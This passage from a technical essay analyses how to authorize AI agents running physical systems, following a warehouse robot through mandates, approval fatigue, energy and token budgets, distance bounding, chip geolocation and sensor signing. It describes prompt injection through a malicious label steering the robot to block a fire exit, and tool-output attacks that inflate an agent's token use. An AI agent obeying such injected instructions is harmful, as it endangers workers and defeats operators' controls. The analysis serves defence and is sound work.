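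No official standard yet specifies which of these designs to use. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's for approvals, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. They want the project to produce a practice guide but leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so a delivery company's robot at someone else's warehouse would probably fall outside the first phase. Galluzzo is due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026. In another NIST report, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that existing security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

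### The objection from intent

The main objection to relying on these designs is that hardware shows where a request came from, not whether anyone intended it. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that attesting a program effectively attests its behaviour only if the code fixes that behaviour in advance. An agent's code doesn't fix its behaviour, so an intact machine can run an agent following an attacker's instructions. Otsuka and colleagues call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none.

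Even so, these mechanisms greatly reduce what an attacker can do with an injected agent. If the robot's agent follows instructions on a malicious label, the motor controller and the fleet server still require signed requests, and the mandate still covers only pallet moves in aisles 1 to 9.

| What the agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Send its key to the attacker | The key can't leave the chip |
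| Send its access token to the attacker | The token works only with the agent's key |
| Repeat yesterday's signed request | The service expects a new challenge and a higher counter |
| Sign in at an imitation of the fleet server | The authenticator has no key for that address |
| Open the fire doors | The mandate doesn't include doors |
| Ask another agent to open them on its authority | It can't delegate permission that it lacks |
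| Set a pallet down in front of a fire exit in aisle 7 | Only a human who has to approve the move and notices the exit |

An attacker who hijacks an agent whose key is bound to its device has to keep steering that agent, whereas a stolen bearer token would let him act without it. He can take only the actions in the agent's mandate, and each signed request leaves a record that an investigator can use.

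The operator could stop the robot from leaving a pallet at the fire exit by adding a list of permitted drop points to the mandate. But another label could carry an instruction to put a heavy pallet on a fragile one, or to keep moving the same pallet until the robot's battery runs out. A tighter mandate prevents more harmful actions but makes the agent less useful, and nobody can list every harmful use of a permitted action in advance. A spending cap puts a definite limit on the loss from a payment agent, but there is no equivalent limit on the harm a robot can cause when it is allowed to move half a tonne.

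Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on what it means for a principal to allow a request. If it means that the request falls within a mandate the principal signed, a service can check that, provided the software separating the agent from other programs works. But if the principal must be willing to agree to the specific request on seeing it, only the principal can confirm that.

### Approval fatigue

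Asking the principal about every request can close this gap only if people read what they approve. NIST warns that when agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. Ganesan limits approvals to actions listed in the mandate, but says only user studies can show whether people review them carefully.

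Suppose the robot makes 200 trips in a shift and a supervisor spends 15 seconds on each request. Reviewing them all takes 50 minutes, much of it spent on trips that are obviously harmless. An injected agent can also ask repeatedly. If the supervisor approves a harmful request 5% of the time, and each decision is independent, then 20 attempts give the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one approval. The system should therefore suspend the agent after a few refusals.

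SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, also argues that approving each interaction won't scale. It proposes giving the agent a lasting identity, tied to its hardware, software and owner, and short-lived permissions for particular tasks. NIST mentions a similar approach in which a person approves a "flight plan" for a whole task. The supervisor might approve 40 pallet moves at the start of a shift, and the robot would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan. An injected instruction to use a different drop point would then produce one unusual request instead of another routine one.

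The supervisor still needs enough information to judge that request. Most security keys have no screen, so the person has to trust a phone or computer to display what the key will sign. The description "set down pallet 88 at the east end of aisle 7" is accurate but doesn't mention the fire exit. A supervisor who doesn't know the building would need a map with the exit marked on it.

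## Physical resource limits as conditions and as evidence

A supervisor who approves a pallet move assumes that the robot can finish it. Premise 4 is that the resource figures are true and limit what the agent can do. A limit can be a condition, where the policy permits an action only if the battery, temperature, payload, memory or compute budget is acceptable. It can be a ceiling that applies regardless of the software, such as a fuse, a motor's maximum torque or a capped network link. It can also be evidence of identity or location, because a device that replies within a few billionths of a second must be nearby.

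### Whether the battery holds enough

Suppose the robot's battery holds 1,000 watt-hours (Wh) when full and its gauge reads 30%, indicating 300 Wh. Moving the pallet and returning to the charger takes 250 Wh, so the policy grants the request with 50 Wh to spare. If the gauge reads eight percentage points too high, the battery has only 220 Wh left. The robot will run out before it gets back, so the policy should have denied the request. If the gauge reads too low, the policy may deny a job the robot could have done, which usually only causes a delay.

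The policy should therefore use the lowest charge consistent with the reading. For capacity C, reading g, maximum gauge error e and required energy E, the condition is

C(g − e) ≥ E.

With a possible error of eight points, the gauge has to read at least 33% before the robot may go.

Errors of this size can build up within a day. Many gauges estimate charge by adding up the current that flows in and out. On a 48-volt battery, a current sensor that fails to detect 0.1 amps leaves 4.8 Wh uncounted every hour, or 80 Wh in under 17 hours. Capacity also falls with age. If an old battery holds only 800 Wh when full, an accurate reading of 30% means 240 Wh, which is too little for the job. The job's 250 Wh requirement is also an estimate, and a heavy pallet or a detour can raise the energy actually needed.

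*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorization layer that decides whether an agent may act based on the proposed action, the policy and the state of the system. It refuses or defers when any of these is missing. The prototype refused or deferred in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop. A robot whose battery gauge stops responding should likewise stay where it is. The layer also puts a hash of the system state into each permit, and the enforcement point rejects the permit if the state no longer matches. A battery's charge changes constantly, so a hash of the exact figure would invalidate every permit within moments. The operator would have to record something more stable, such as "above 33%". The hash shows which figure the policy used, but not whether the gauge was right.

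### Who does the metering

A compromised agent that reports its own battery level can report whatever level the policy requires. A separate battery controller is a better source, provided the agent's computer can read it but not change its settings. The charging station offers an independent check. If it delivers 600 Wh to refill a battery that had supposedly lost 400 Wh, charging losses are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the operator should test the gauge.

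The same problem arises with computing. Providers of AI models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, put the metering in a gateway, a program outside the agent that handles all its calls to models and tools. Before each model call, the gateway reserves

q = input tokens + a small metering margin + maximum output tokens.

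Afterwards it charges for the tokens the model actually used and releases the rest. The system that runs the model enforces the maximum output, so a call can't exceed its reservation and the total can't exceed the overall cap.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens left and sends a 6,000-token request that allows up to 2,000 tokens of output. The gateway reserves 8,000, not counting the margin. If the model writes 500 tokens, the gateway deducts 6,500 and releases 1,500, which leaves the agent with 3,500. Without reservations, the agent could send two such requests at once. Each would fit within the remaining 10,000, but together they could use 16,000.

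The gateway also gives each subtask its budget only once, so an agent can't get more by retrying, restarting or changing its name. The warehouse operator could likewise reserve 250 Wh of battery charge as soon as it approves the pallet move. Otherwise the agent could request a second job, and the policy could count the same charge twice.

### Deliberate exhaustion

An attacker may want the agent to use up its budget. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text that tool servers send to agents. The altered text describes the task as having many segments and asks for a long, useless list of values with each one. The server answers each call with a progress notice and returns the real result only after the last segment. The agent usually still completes its task, so checking the final answer doesn't reveal the attack.

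The tests covered six models released in 2024 and 2025. In the most extreme case, average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of 658. The factor is that high partly because the normal output was so short. The tests used only requests that normally need a single tool, and longer tasks might show smaller multiples. One version of Llama, whose normal output was longer, still went from 260 tokens to 81,830. In 96.2% of that model's queries, the attack worked and the answer was still correct, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

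If the robot's onboard computer normally uses 0.1 Wh to plan a route, a 560-fold increase brings this to 56 Wh, more than the 50 Wh the battery had to spare. A malicious tool could therefore leave the robot without enough charge to return, even without accessing the motors.

It is unclear how common such attacks are outside the laboratory. *Clawdrain* (2026) examines attacks through third-party skills, which are persistent instructions that users install in an agent. It notes that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

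Chen and colleagues tested their gateway mainly on simulated customer-service tasks, comparing the same agent with and without it. When they padded a tool's reply with 512 kibibytes of repetitive text, the unprotected agent used 912,800 tokens, and the gateway cut this by 76.9%. When the attack consisted of false timeout errors, the gateway cut token use by only 5.1%. With no attack, the agent using one of the two models tested completed 76% of tasks both with and without the gateway, at almost the same cost.

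A cap limits the bill, but an attacker may still keep the agent from finishing its work. Under the heaviest version of an attack that kept adding text to the agent's context, the protected agent completed 43% of tasks and the unprotected one 57%. Chen and colleagues set aside part of the budget for recovering from interruptions. Across all intensities of that attack, the protected agent completed 58% of tasks with this reserve and 21% without it. Stopping the robot while the pallet is in the air can be dangerous, so the operator should keep a reserve that the robot may use only to lower its load and get out of the way.

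Drones face similar attacks, and the survey *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists battery depletion among them. An attacker may not need to drain the battery, though. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) considers a drone that guards a site and must return to base to recharge. The attacker can't read its battery level, but a drone drifting towards its base is probably low on charge, so someone who watches for long enough can predict when the site will be unguarded. A warehouse that uses robots to watch its doors at night would have the same weakness if the robots all recharged on a regular schedule.

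### Ceilings in software and in hardware

The gateway's cap limits the agent's model use only if the agent can't reach a model any other way. Chen and colleagues assume that it can't, and that nobody compromises the gateway. Fatmi tested a similar assumption by calling tools directly, using a different software route and replaying old permits, with 10,000 attempts each. None succeeded. But he also reports that 99.93% of execution attempts respected the boundary in normal operation, which by his definition means that about 7 in every 10,000 ran without a valid permit. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

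A hardware limit can hold even when an attacker controls all the software on the agent's computer, provided that software can't change the limit. Many motor drives store their torque limit as a number in firmware, and if the agent's computer can rewrite that number, the limit is no stronger than a software quota. A fuse has no setting to rewrite, but it tolerates brief overloads because the metal has to heat up before it melts. It protects the wiring from fire but would not keep a robot from hitting someone.

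A ceiling also limits only one quantity. Suppose the robot and its pallet have a mass of 400 kilograms, and the motors can push with at most 200 newtons. The robot can then accelerate by no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, it reaches at most 1.4 metres per second after two metres, but it can keep accelerating down the aisle, so the operator needs a separate speed limit. If the motors also do the braking, the torque limit limits braking too. The robot would then need 1.44 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, compared with 0.45 metres at the deceleration in Or's example, so a limit intended to make it gentler could make a collision more likely.

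Network caps have a similar weakness. At one megabit per second, a thief needs at least 31 hours to copy a 14-gigabyte model off the robot, which gives the operator a day to notice. But a 32-byte password takes only about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and the cap doesn't prevent an order to open the fire doors, which is just as short. A cap on one robot's link also doesn't help if the agent can send data through another robot.

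Operators use software quotas despite these risks because quotas can count what the operator cares about, such as how often the agent moves the same pallet, and because a manager can raise them on a busy day. Hardware limits respond instead to amps, newtons and bits. An operator can use quotas for everyday control and set the hardware ceiling at the worst outcome it is willing to accept if the software fails.

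### Distance bounding

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. Distance bounding uses this fact: a verifier measures how long another device, the prover, takes to answer. Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented a distance-bounding protocol in 1993. *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (2020) divides their protocol into three phases.

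1. The prover chooses a string of random bits and commits to them, which means it sends a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends random bits one at a time. The prover combines each with its next secret bit and replies immediately, and the verifier times every reply.
3. The prover reveals its bits and authenticates the exchange. The verifier checks the bits, the authentication and the times.

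A distant prover could try to appear closer by replying before the challenge arrives, but it would have to guess each bit. Its chance of guessing 20 bits in a row correctly is less than one in a million.

*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) gives the distance as

d = c(τ − tₚ)/2,

where c is the speed of light, τ is the round-trip time and tₚ is the time the prover takes to process a challenge. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and has to go both ways, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by about 15 centimetres. If a reply takes 140 nanoseconds and processing accounts for 100 of them, the prover is 6 metres away.

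That calculation is only safe if processing really takes 100 nanoseconds. A dishonest prover with a faster circuit might need only 20. It could then reply in 140 nanoseconds from 18 metres away, and the verifier would place it at 6 metres. *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding for groups of devices, therefore requires the processing time to be negligible, so the prover does only a trivial operation on each bit and leaves the slow cryptography until the end.

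A verifier that only has to check whether a device is within a certain range can set a time limit for the response. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) calculates the limit by adding the longest permitted processing time to light's round-trip time. For a range of 10 metres and 5 nanoseconds of processing, the limit is about 72 nanoseconds. A device that needed no processing time could pass from up to 10.75 metres away. The paper lists contactless payments, car keys and access cards as systems that need this protection, because an attacker can relay their messages from far away. Relaying takes time, so it can only make the device appear farther away.

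Distance bounding could show that a chip with the robot's key is in the aisle. An ordinary TPM is far too slow for the timed exchange, since in the 300 milliseconds that Sakurai gives for a fast quote, light could travel 45,000 kilometres and back. The robot would need a radio with its own key and a circuit built for quick replies. The result would then show only where that radio is, and someone could remove it from the robot and leave it in the aisle while the planning program ran elsewhere.

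Distance bounding also gives only an upper bound on distance, so it can support a rule that something must be near but not a rule that it must be far away. Suppose each worker carries a badge and the robot may move only if no badge is within five metres. If a fault or an attack delays a badge's reply, the badge appears to be farther away than it is, and the robot may drive at the person wearing it.

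### Locating AI chips by delay

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips want to know where the chips end up. In one proposal, trusted servers called landmarks, at known locations, send challenges to a chip, which signs its replies with a built-in key. As in distance bounding, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, but here the messages cross the internet. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Even if the signals travelled at the full speed of light, the chip would be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out any Chinese city. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

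*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes estimating a chip's location by combining the delays from several landmarks. Indirect routes and congestion make the estimate less precise, so the paper suggests using past measurements to infer the chip's most likely location. It does not consider such methods sufficient on their own. It also suggests that a chip could determine its own location and restrict its operation in places under export controls, in which case the evidence of location would also limit what the chip can do.

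Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this location verification method as highly effective among options that could be ready in about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips without prescribing a technique, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

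Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge several ways to cheat. A smuggler can add delay to hide where a chip is. The added delay can't make the chip look closer to any one landmark, but if the system estimates distance from delay, adding different amounts for different landmarks moves the chip's apparent position. A smuggler can also use a faster line than the system expects. Suppose chips 1,000 kilometres away usually take 20 milliseconds to respond because internet routes are indirect, and the landmark accepts any response within that time. A chip 2,000 kilometres away could then pass by using a straight private fibre. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the measurements. Placing more landmarks near suspected smuggling routes makes the first two methods harder, and inspectors can compare the result with a registry of where each chip should be.

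The method also fails when a chip is switched off or disconnected, so it would miss a chip diverted during shipping. As an alternative to inspecting data centres in person, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, to confirm that the chips are still in the authorized country. A cargo aircraft can travel halfway round the world in a day, so this deadline relies less on travel time than on the difficulty of getting a smuggled chip back through customs in time.

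The warehouse operator could use network delay to confirm that a rented server is in roughly the promised region, but not to tell whether it is in the provider's guarded data centre or in a garage across the road.

### Checking software with a stopwatch

Researchers have also used time limits to check what software a device runs when it has no TPM or other protected key. SWATT (2004) was designed for simple embedded devices, and Pioneer (2005) for more complex processors. The verifier sends a random challenge, which determines the order in which the device reads its own memory to compute a checksum. Malware can keep a clean copy of any code it has replaced and read from that copy instead. But because the order is unpredictable, it has to check whether each address falls within the replaced code, which takes extra time.

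Suppose an old motor controller runs at 10 million cycles per second and reads a million addresses at 20 cycles each. Without malware, it finishes in 2.0 seconds. If malware adds a check that takes two cycles per address, the controller needs 2.2 seconds, and a verifier with a limit of 2.1 seconds detects the malware.

An attacker who speeds up the controller by 10% brings the time back to 2.0 seconds. Or he can forward the challenge to a laptop with a copy of the approved software, which might finish in a tenth of a second and leave almost two seconds for passing messages. *Attestation Waves* (2021) describes this as a proxy attack. The verifier therefore has to identify exactly which hardware it is testing and make sure the device can't use another computer. It also needs a direct connection to the device, because ordinary network delays could hide a difference of a fifth of a second.

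Some attacks do not require better hardware. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated two on commodity sensors. In one, they compressed the legitimate code to make room for malware. In the other, they used a return-oriented rootkit, which strings together fragments of code already on the device. They also broke SWATT and argued that it would be difficult to repair. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), which proposes a new software-only method, calls SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic because neither has a proven limit on how much work an attacker can hide.

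*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, recommends software-based attestation for devices already in service when nobody can add components to them. A mechanic could connect the old controller by cable, switch off its radios and run the test during maintenance. Without a key, the answer doesn't identify the device, so the mechanic has to check that the cable leads to the right one.

Timed checksums depend on the speed of the device's controller, so the limit set by an old controller no longer holds if someone replaces it with a faster chip. Distance bounding has a firmer basis because no attacker can send a signal faster than light.

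### Ability and permission

Even if the battery gauge is accurate, the motors stay below their torque limit and a radio exchange places the robot in aisle 7, an injected agent can still block the fire exit. Setting the pallet down there takes no more energy or force than setting it down at the correct spot two metres away. The policy would have good reason to refuse the trip if the robot lacked the charge for it, but sufficient charge shows only that the robot can make the trip, not that its principal permits it.

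## The origin of a sensor reading: signing at the sensor

Besides the battery level, the policy needs a distance reading from the robot's laser scanner to check whether anyone is standing in the aisle. Premise 5 is that this reading came unaltered from the sensor, but several components handle it on its way to the policy, and any of them could change it.

### From a laser pulse to a number

Suppose a worker stands 0.8 metres in front of the robot. The scanner sends out a pulse of light, which returns after about 5.3 nanoseconds. A detector, or transducer, turns the returning light into an electrical pulse, and a converter turns the delay into a number. The scanner's firmware calculates a distance from that number and sends the distance over a bus, the wiring between the scanner and the robot's computer. A driver on the computer reads the message, and the operating system passes it to the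 planning program, which finds the smallest distance in the scan and gives it to the agent and the policy as the clearance.

| Stage | How the value could change |
|---|---|
| Light and detector | Someone stages a false scene or swaps the scanner |
| Converter and scanner firmware | Someone changes a setting or a calibration constant |
| Bus | A device on the wires replaces the message or sends the scanner commands |
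| Driver | A bug or altered code writes a different number |
| Operating system | Another program injects readings or repeats old ones |
| Planning program | Altered code reports a different clearance |

*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) describes how researchers have attacked several of these stages. One group manipulated the bus to a phone's fingerprint reader and bypassed the limit on failed attempts. Another injected bus commands that changed the operating modes or sampling rates of a drone's sensors. On Android phones, malicious apps could read and inject the sensor events that other apps relied on. In August 2026 Bosch published an advisory warning that a malformed reply from a fake sensor could corrupt the measurements in its sensor driver software.

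A signature protects a value only from the point of signing onward. Let x₀ be the physical quantity, and let each stage compute

xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁).

If stage j signs its output, a valid signature shows that the value received is xⱼ, but gives no evidence that stages 1 to j worked correctly. Suppose an altered driver adds 2.2 metres to every distance, so that 0.8 becomes 3.0. If the scanner signed 0.8, the policy can reject the altered value. If the operating system signs after the driver has run, the policy receives a valid signature on 3.0. Signing earlier leaves fewer stages unprotected, but the earliest possible point is after the converter has produced a number.

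### Attesting the software that reads the sensor

Early work on this problem concerned phone users who fake their location or alter their photographs. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a 2010 workshop paper by Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman, proposes two designs. In the first, which needs only a TPM, a small trusted program isolated from the operating system and the apps reads the sensor, adds the time and has the TPM sign the result. The second builds signing into each sensor, which is more secure but requires new hardware. The sensor's signature also protects the reading as it crosses the bus, where the first design leaves it unprotected.

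In the patent application *Trusted Sensors* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2011), a sensor can increase a secure counter in the phone's central security module before signing a reading and include the new value, so that older readings have lower numbers. The owner can also register the sensors as belonging to a particular device. The patent application also suggests comparing the times on different sensors' readings to check that they came from the same device. Matching times are weak evidence by themselves, since two devices can take readings at the same moment.

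In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built the software version for satellite positioning receivers. On a PC, they modified the hypervisor so that only a protected virtual machine could use the receiver's port, which appeared empty to the main operating system. On Arm processors, they ran the sensor software in TrustZone, Arm's TEE. They chose software because sensors sell at low margins and adding signing logic would raise their price. The operator has to trust the sensor's driver, along with the hypervisor on a PC or everything in TrustZone's protected area on Arm.

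Liu and colleagues also found that signing the value alone can be unsafe. Some positioning receivers have a simulation mode that reports made-up locations, and a signature on such a location would still be valid. The researchers therefore sign the reading together with the settings needed to interpret it, such as a camera's exposure and flash mode, or a field that shows whether a receiver's position is simulated. The policy then has to check that field.

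The same system can tie a secret to a sensor reading. An application encrypts the secret together with a short program that states the policy, and the trusted software decrypts it only if a new reading satisfies that program. Liu and colleagues used this to make a storage partition available only on company premises. A warehouse operator could release the robot's credential for the loading-bay doors only when the robot is there.

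Signatures made at the sensor are harder to use when the reading is processed afterwards. For example, a scanner may sign a scan containing a thousand distances when the policy needs only the smallest. Either the robot sends the whole scan, or the planning program checks the scanner's signature, finds the smallest distance and signs the result. In the second case, the operator also needs attestation of the planning program, because an altered version could verify a genuine scan and then report a false distance.

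### Limiting which program may read the sensor

Many sensors connect to microcontrollers too simple for a hypervisor or TrustZone. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, a design for such chips, which typically run at 1 to 16 megahertz. VERSA is meant to protect privacy by stopping malware from reading a sensor, even when the malware controls all the other software on the device.

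On such a chip, a program reads a sensor by reading certain memory addresses. VERSA adds a small hardware monitor that blocks these addresses by default. To permit a reading, a trusted controller, such as a home gateway or server, sends a program S, a number n that rises with every request, and the token

HMAC(KDF(n, K), S),

where K is a key that the controller shares with the device. The device recomputes the token from the program in its memory. If the two match, the program may run once, from its first instruction to its last. The monitor resets the chip if any other code reads the sensor, or if an interrupt or another component breaks into the run. After a reset, the chip erases its working memory before ordinary software can start.

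De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that the monitor enforces these rules, using an automated check that took almost four hours. Together with the attestation design it builds on, VERSA adds about 14% to the processor's logic blocks and 7% to its registers. Checking the program before each run takes 100 to 200 milliseconds at 10 megahertz, during which a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 12 to 24 centimetres. One run can include many readings, but the chip can't handle interrupts during that run.

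Malware can alter an encrypted reading even if it can't decrypt it. Two of the three test programs encrypt their output with a one-time pad, which combines each bit of the reading with one bit of the key. Suppose the reading is 2 metres, or 0010 in binary. Malware that flips the first encrypted bit changes the decrypted value to 1010, or 10 metres, without learning the key. VERSA lets developers choose the encryption method, so an operator who uses the readings for authorization should choose one that detects changes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leave it to the controller to check the authorized program for bugs, so the operator has to do that as well.

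### Encrypting before ordinary software sees the value

SensorGuard-RV removes the need to trust the sensor's driver. Noori and Shepherd built it on a reprogrammable chip with a small processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, and connected it to a common accelerometer.

1. Trusted firmware sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate. It then operates a switch that gives a fixed hardware controller sole use of the sensor until the next reset.
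2. When software requests a reading, the controller sends the sensor the same read command every time and receives four bytes.
3. The controller encrypts the reading with Ascon, a lightweight cipher that NIST has standardized, and adds a tag that reveals any change.
4. Ordinary software copies the resulting 24-byte packet through memory.
5. A new processor instruction checks the tag and decrypts the reading. It puts the value in a processor register only if the tag is correct and the packet is newer than the last one accepted.

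The switch also cuts off the processor's ordinary connection to the sensor's replies. Otherwise malware could listen to the raw values while the controller encrypted them. To prevent replay, the encryption uses the nonce

N = E ‖ s,

where s is a counter and E is a random 96-bit value that the hardware draws at each handover. A packet with an old counter value fails the order check, and a packet from before a reset fails because E has changed. Software can't read E or the key.

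If a check fails, the instruction returns zero. A valid reading can also be zero, because a robot rolling at constant speed on a level floor has no acceleration in either measured direction. The program therefore has to check a separate status value to tell a genuine zero from a rejected packet.

In the threat model, the attacker controls all software running below the processor's most privileged mode and any component that can reach memory. The attacker can read, alter, replay or withhold packets and can reset the system. Noori and Shepherd trust the accelerometer, its wiring, the most privileged firmware and the program that uses the reading. They exclude physical attacks, key extraction and false physical stimuli. The wires between the accelerometer and the controller therefore have no cryptographic protection. If someone attached a device that sent false values over them, the controller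 would encrypt and tag those values as usual.

A protected reading takes 5,191 clock cycles, or 51.9 microseconds. Of those cycles, 4,901 are used to communicate with the sensor and 30 to encrypt and decrypt the data. The system can complete 19,015 readings a second, 5.3% more than the same processor with an ordinary software driver. This is probably because the fixed controller replaces software that handled each byte separately, but Noori and Shepherd didn't test the controller without encryption, so they can't separate the controller's effect on speed from that of encryption.

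Signing at the sensor raises the number of logic blocks from 1,954 to 5,104, and the two cipher engines account for about 95% of the blocks in the added modules. Estimated power rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts, though nobody measured it on the board. The extra 250 milliwatts would use 6 Wh a day, which is little for a robot with a 1,000 Wh battery but a lot for a sensor that has to run for years on a small cell.

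In tests, the processor rejected packets with altered or incomplete tags, and 10,000 consecutive readings went through without an error. Unlike the VERSA team, Noori and Shepherd haven't formally verified their design. The prototype handles one sensor and four bytes at a time, enough for two of the accelerometer's three axes but not for a laser scan. Software can't change the sensor's settings without a reset, and the key is fixed in the chip's configuration.

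The counter shows the order of readings but not their age, which is a more serious limitation for the robot. Malware can hold back a packet for a minute and then deliver it, and the processor will accept it if no later packet has arrived. A new counter value doesn't guarantee a new measurement either. The accelerometer updates 100 times a second, so at full speed about 190 packets in a row can contain the same measurement. Noori and Shepherd propose a limit on a reading's age as future work.

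Protection also ends at the register. The warehouse server doesn't have the key, so it can't check the tag and has to trust the program on the robot to forward the value correctly.

| Design | Where protection begins | What could still falsify the value |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated program with a TPM | After the trusted driver reads the sensor | A device on the bus, or a flaw in the driver or the isolation |
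| Signing sensor | Inside the sensor | Wrong settings or faulty sensor firmware |
| VERSA | When the authorized program reads the sensor's memory address | A bug in that program, or encryption that doesn't detect changes |
| SensorGuard-RV | In the controller beside the processor | A device on the sensor's wires, or the program that receives the value |

### Signed readings with an outside log

After an accident, the operator may have a reason to alter the readings. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, proposes a record that the operator can't rewrite. The sensor signs its readings and periodically sends a hash to a service outside the operator's control. That service combines many hashes into one and writes it to a public blockchain. The readings stay private, but anyone who later receives one can check it against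 the blockchain.

Signing and logging every reading would use a lot of resources, so each reading contains the hash of the one before it, and only occasional checkpoints go to the log. A single lost reading would break the chain. Saito therefore adds a second link to an earlier reading. If that link goes back three steps, the chain survives two consecutive losses. In simulations of 10,000 readings with up to half of them lost, longer links helped, but extending them beyond about ten steps added little.

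The method assumes that the sensor is tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect any unauthorized change to it. Saito acknowledges that a compromised sensor could otherwise produce false values with valid signatures. The log doesn't help the robot decide whether to move, since an investigator consults it afterwards. It could show that the operator's record of a 0.8-metre clearance existed before the accident and that nobody later changed it to 3.0 metres.

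### Cameras that sign photographs

Some cameras already sign what they record, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera hashes the picture, puts the hash in a record called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that the manufacturer has certified. Editing software can add a signed entry, so a viewer can see that someone cropped the picture and who vouches for the cropped version.

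Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with a firmware update in August 2025. Early the next month, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which combines a new photograph with an image file already on the memory card, even one from a camera without C2PA signing. If the new exposure was almost black, the combined picture looked just like the old one, and the camera still signed it. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and then revoked the certificates it had issued.

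The memory card let outside images in after the light sensor but before signing, so nobody had to steal a key or break the signature. SensorGuard-RV closes this kind of gap by giving its controller only one source of data and one fixed command. The manufacturer of a camera that has to offer many functions must either check every route by which an image can reach the signing step or record in the manifest that the picture includes an older file.

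Revocation also affected photographers who had never used the function, because their pictures had the same kind of certificate. An outside log can help when someone steals a key on a known date, since it shows which pictures existed before the theft. It would not have helped here, because the camera had the flaw from the day it began signing.

### Authenticated satellite messages

In the yard outside the warehouse, the robot could use satellite navigation to check that it is inside its permitted zone. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Each signal contains a message with the satellite's orbit and clock corrections. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered an operational service for authenticating these messages since July 2025. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication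 (OSNMA).

Galileo's satellites send an authentication tag first and normally reveal its key 30 seconds later. If every receiver held the secret key in advance, anyone who owned a receiver could forge messages. The receiver stores the message and checks it when the key arrives. In simplified form, the keys belong to a hash chain like the one behind AMD's versioned keys, so a receiver can check each new key by hashing it back to one it already trusts, but can't calculate the next. A digital signature authenticates the start of the chain. The receiver also needs to know the time to within about half a minute from another source. Otherwise, an attacker could use a key that Galileo has already revealed to forge a message that appears to predate the key's release.

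OSNMA authenticates the contents of the message but not the signal's arrival time, which is what the receiver uses to measure distance. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. Let q be the position of the recording antenna, pᵢ the position of satellite i, b the receiver's clock error and δ the delay that the attacker adds. The receiver then measures

ρᵢ = |q − pᵢ| + c(b + δ).

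The delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as part of its own clock error and calculates q, the position of the recording antenna. If the antenna is in the yard and the robot is on the road, the robot appears to be in the yard. The delay might be a few microseconds, far too short for the half-minute time check to detect. An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals can also delay each by a different amount. Each extra microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite, so the attacker can move the robot's calculated position to a place where he has no antenna.

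### What has to come with the number

Before a policy can act on a signed value such as "3.0 metres", the signed record has to identify the sensor that produced it, and the operator's list has to show that this sensor belongs to this robot. The robot may have one scanner at the front and another at the rear, and if it is about to drive forward, a clear floor behind it is irrelevant.

The record also needs the time of measurement, which may be earlier than the time of signing. A nonce shows only that the signature is new, so the sensor should either take the measurement after it receives the nonce or include a time from a clock that the robot's other software can't change.

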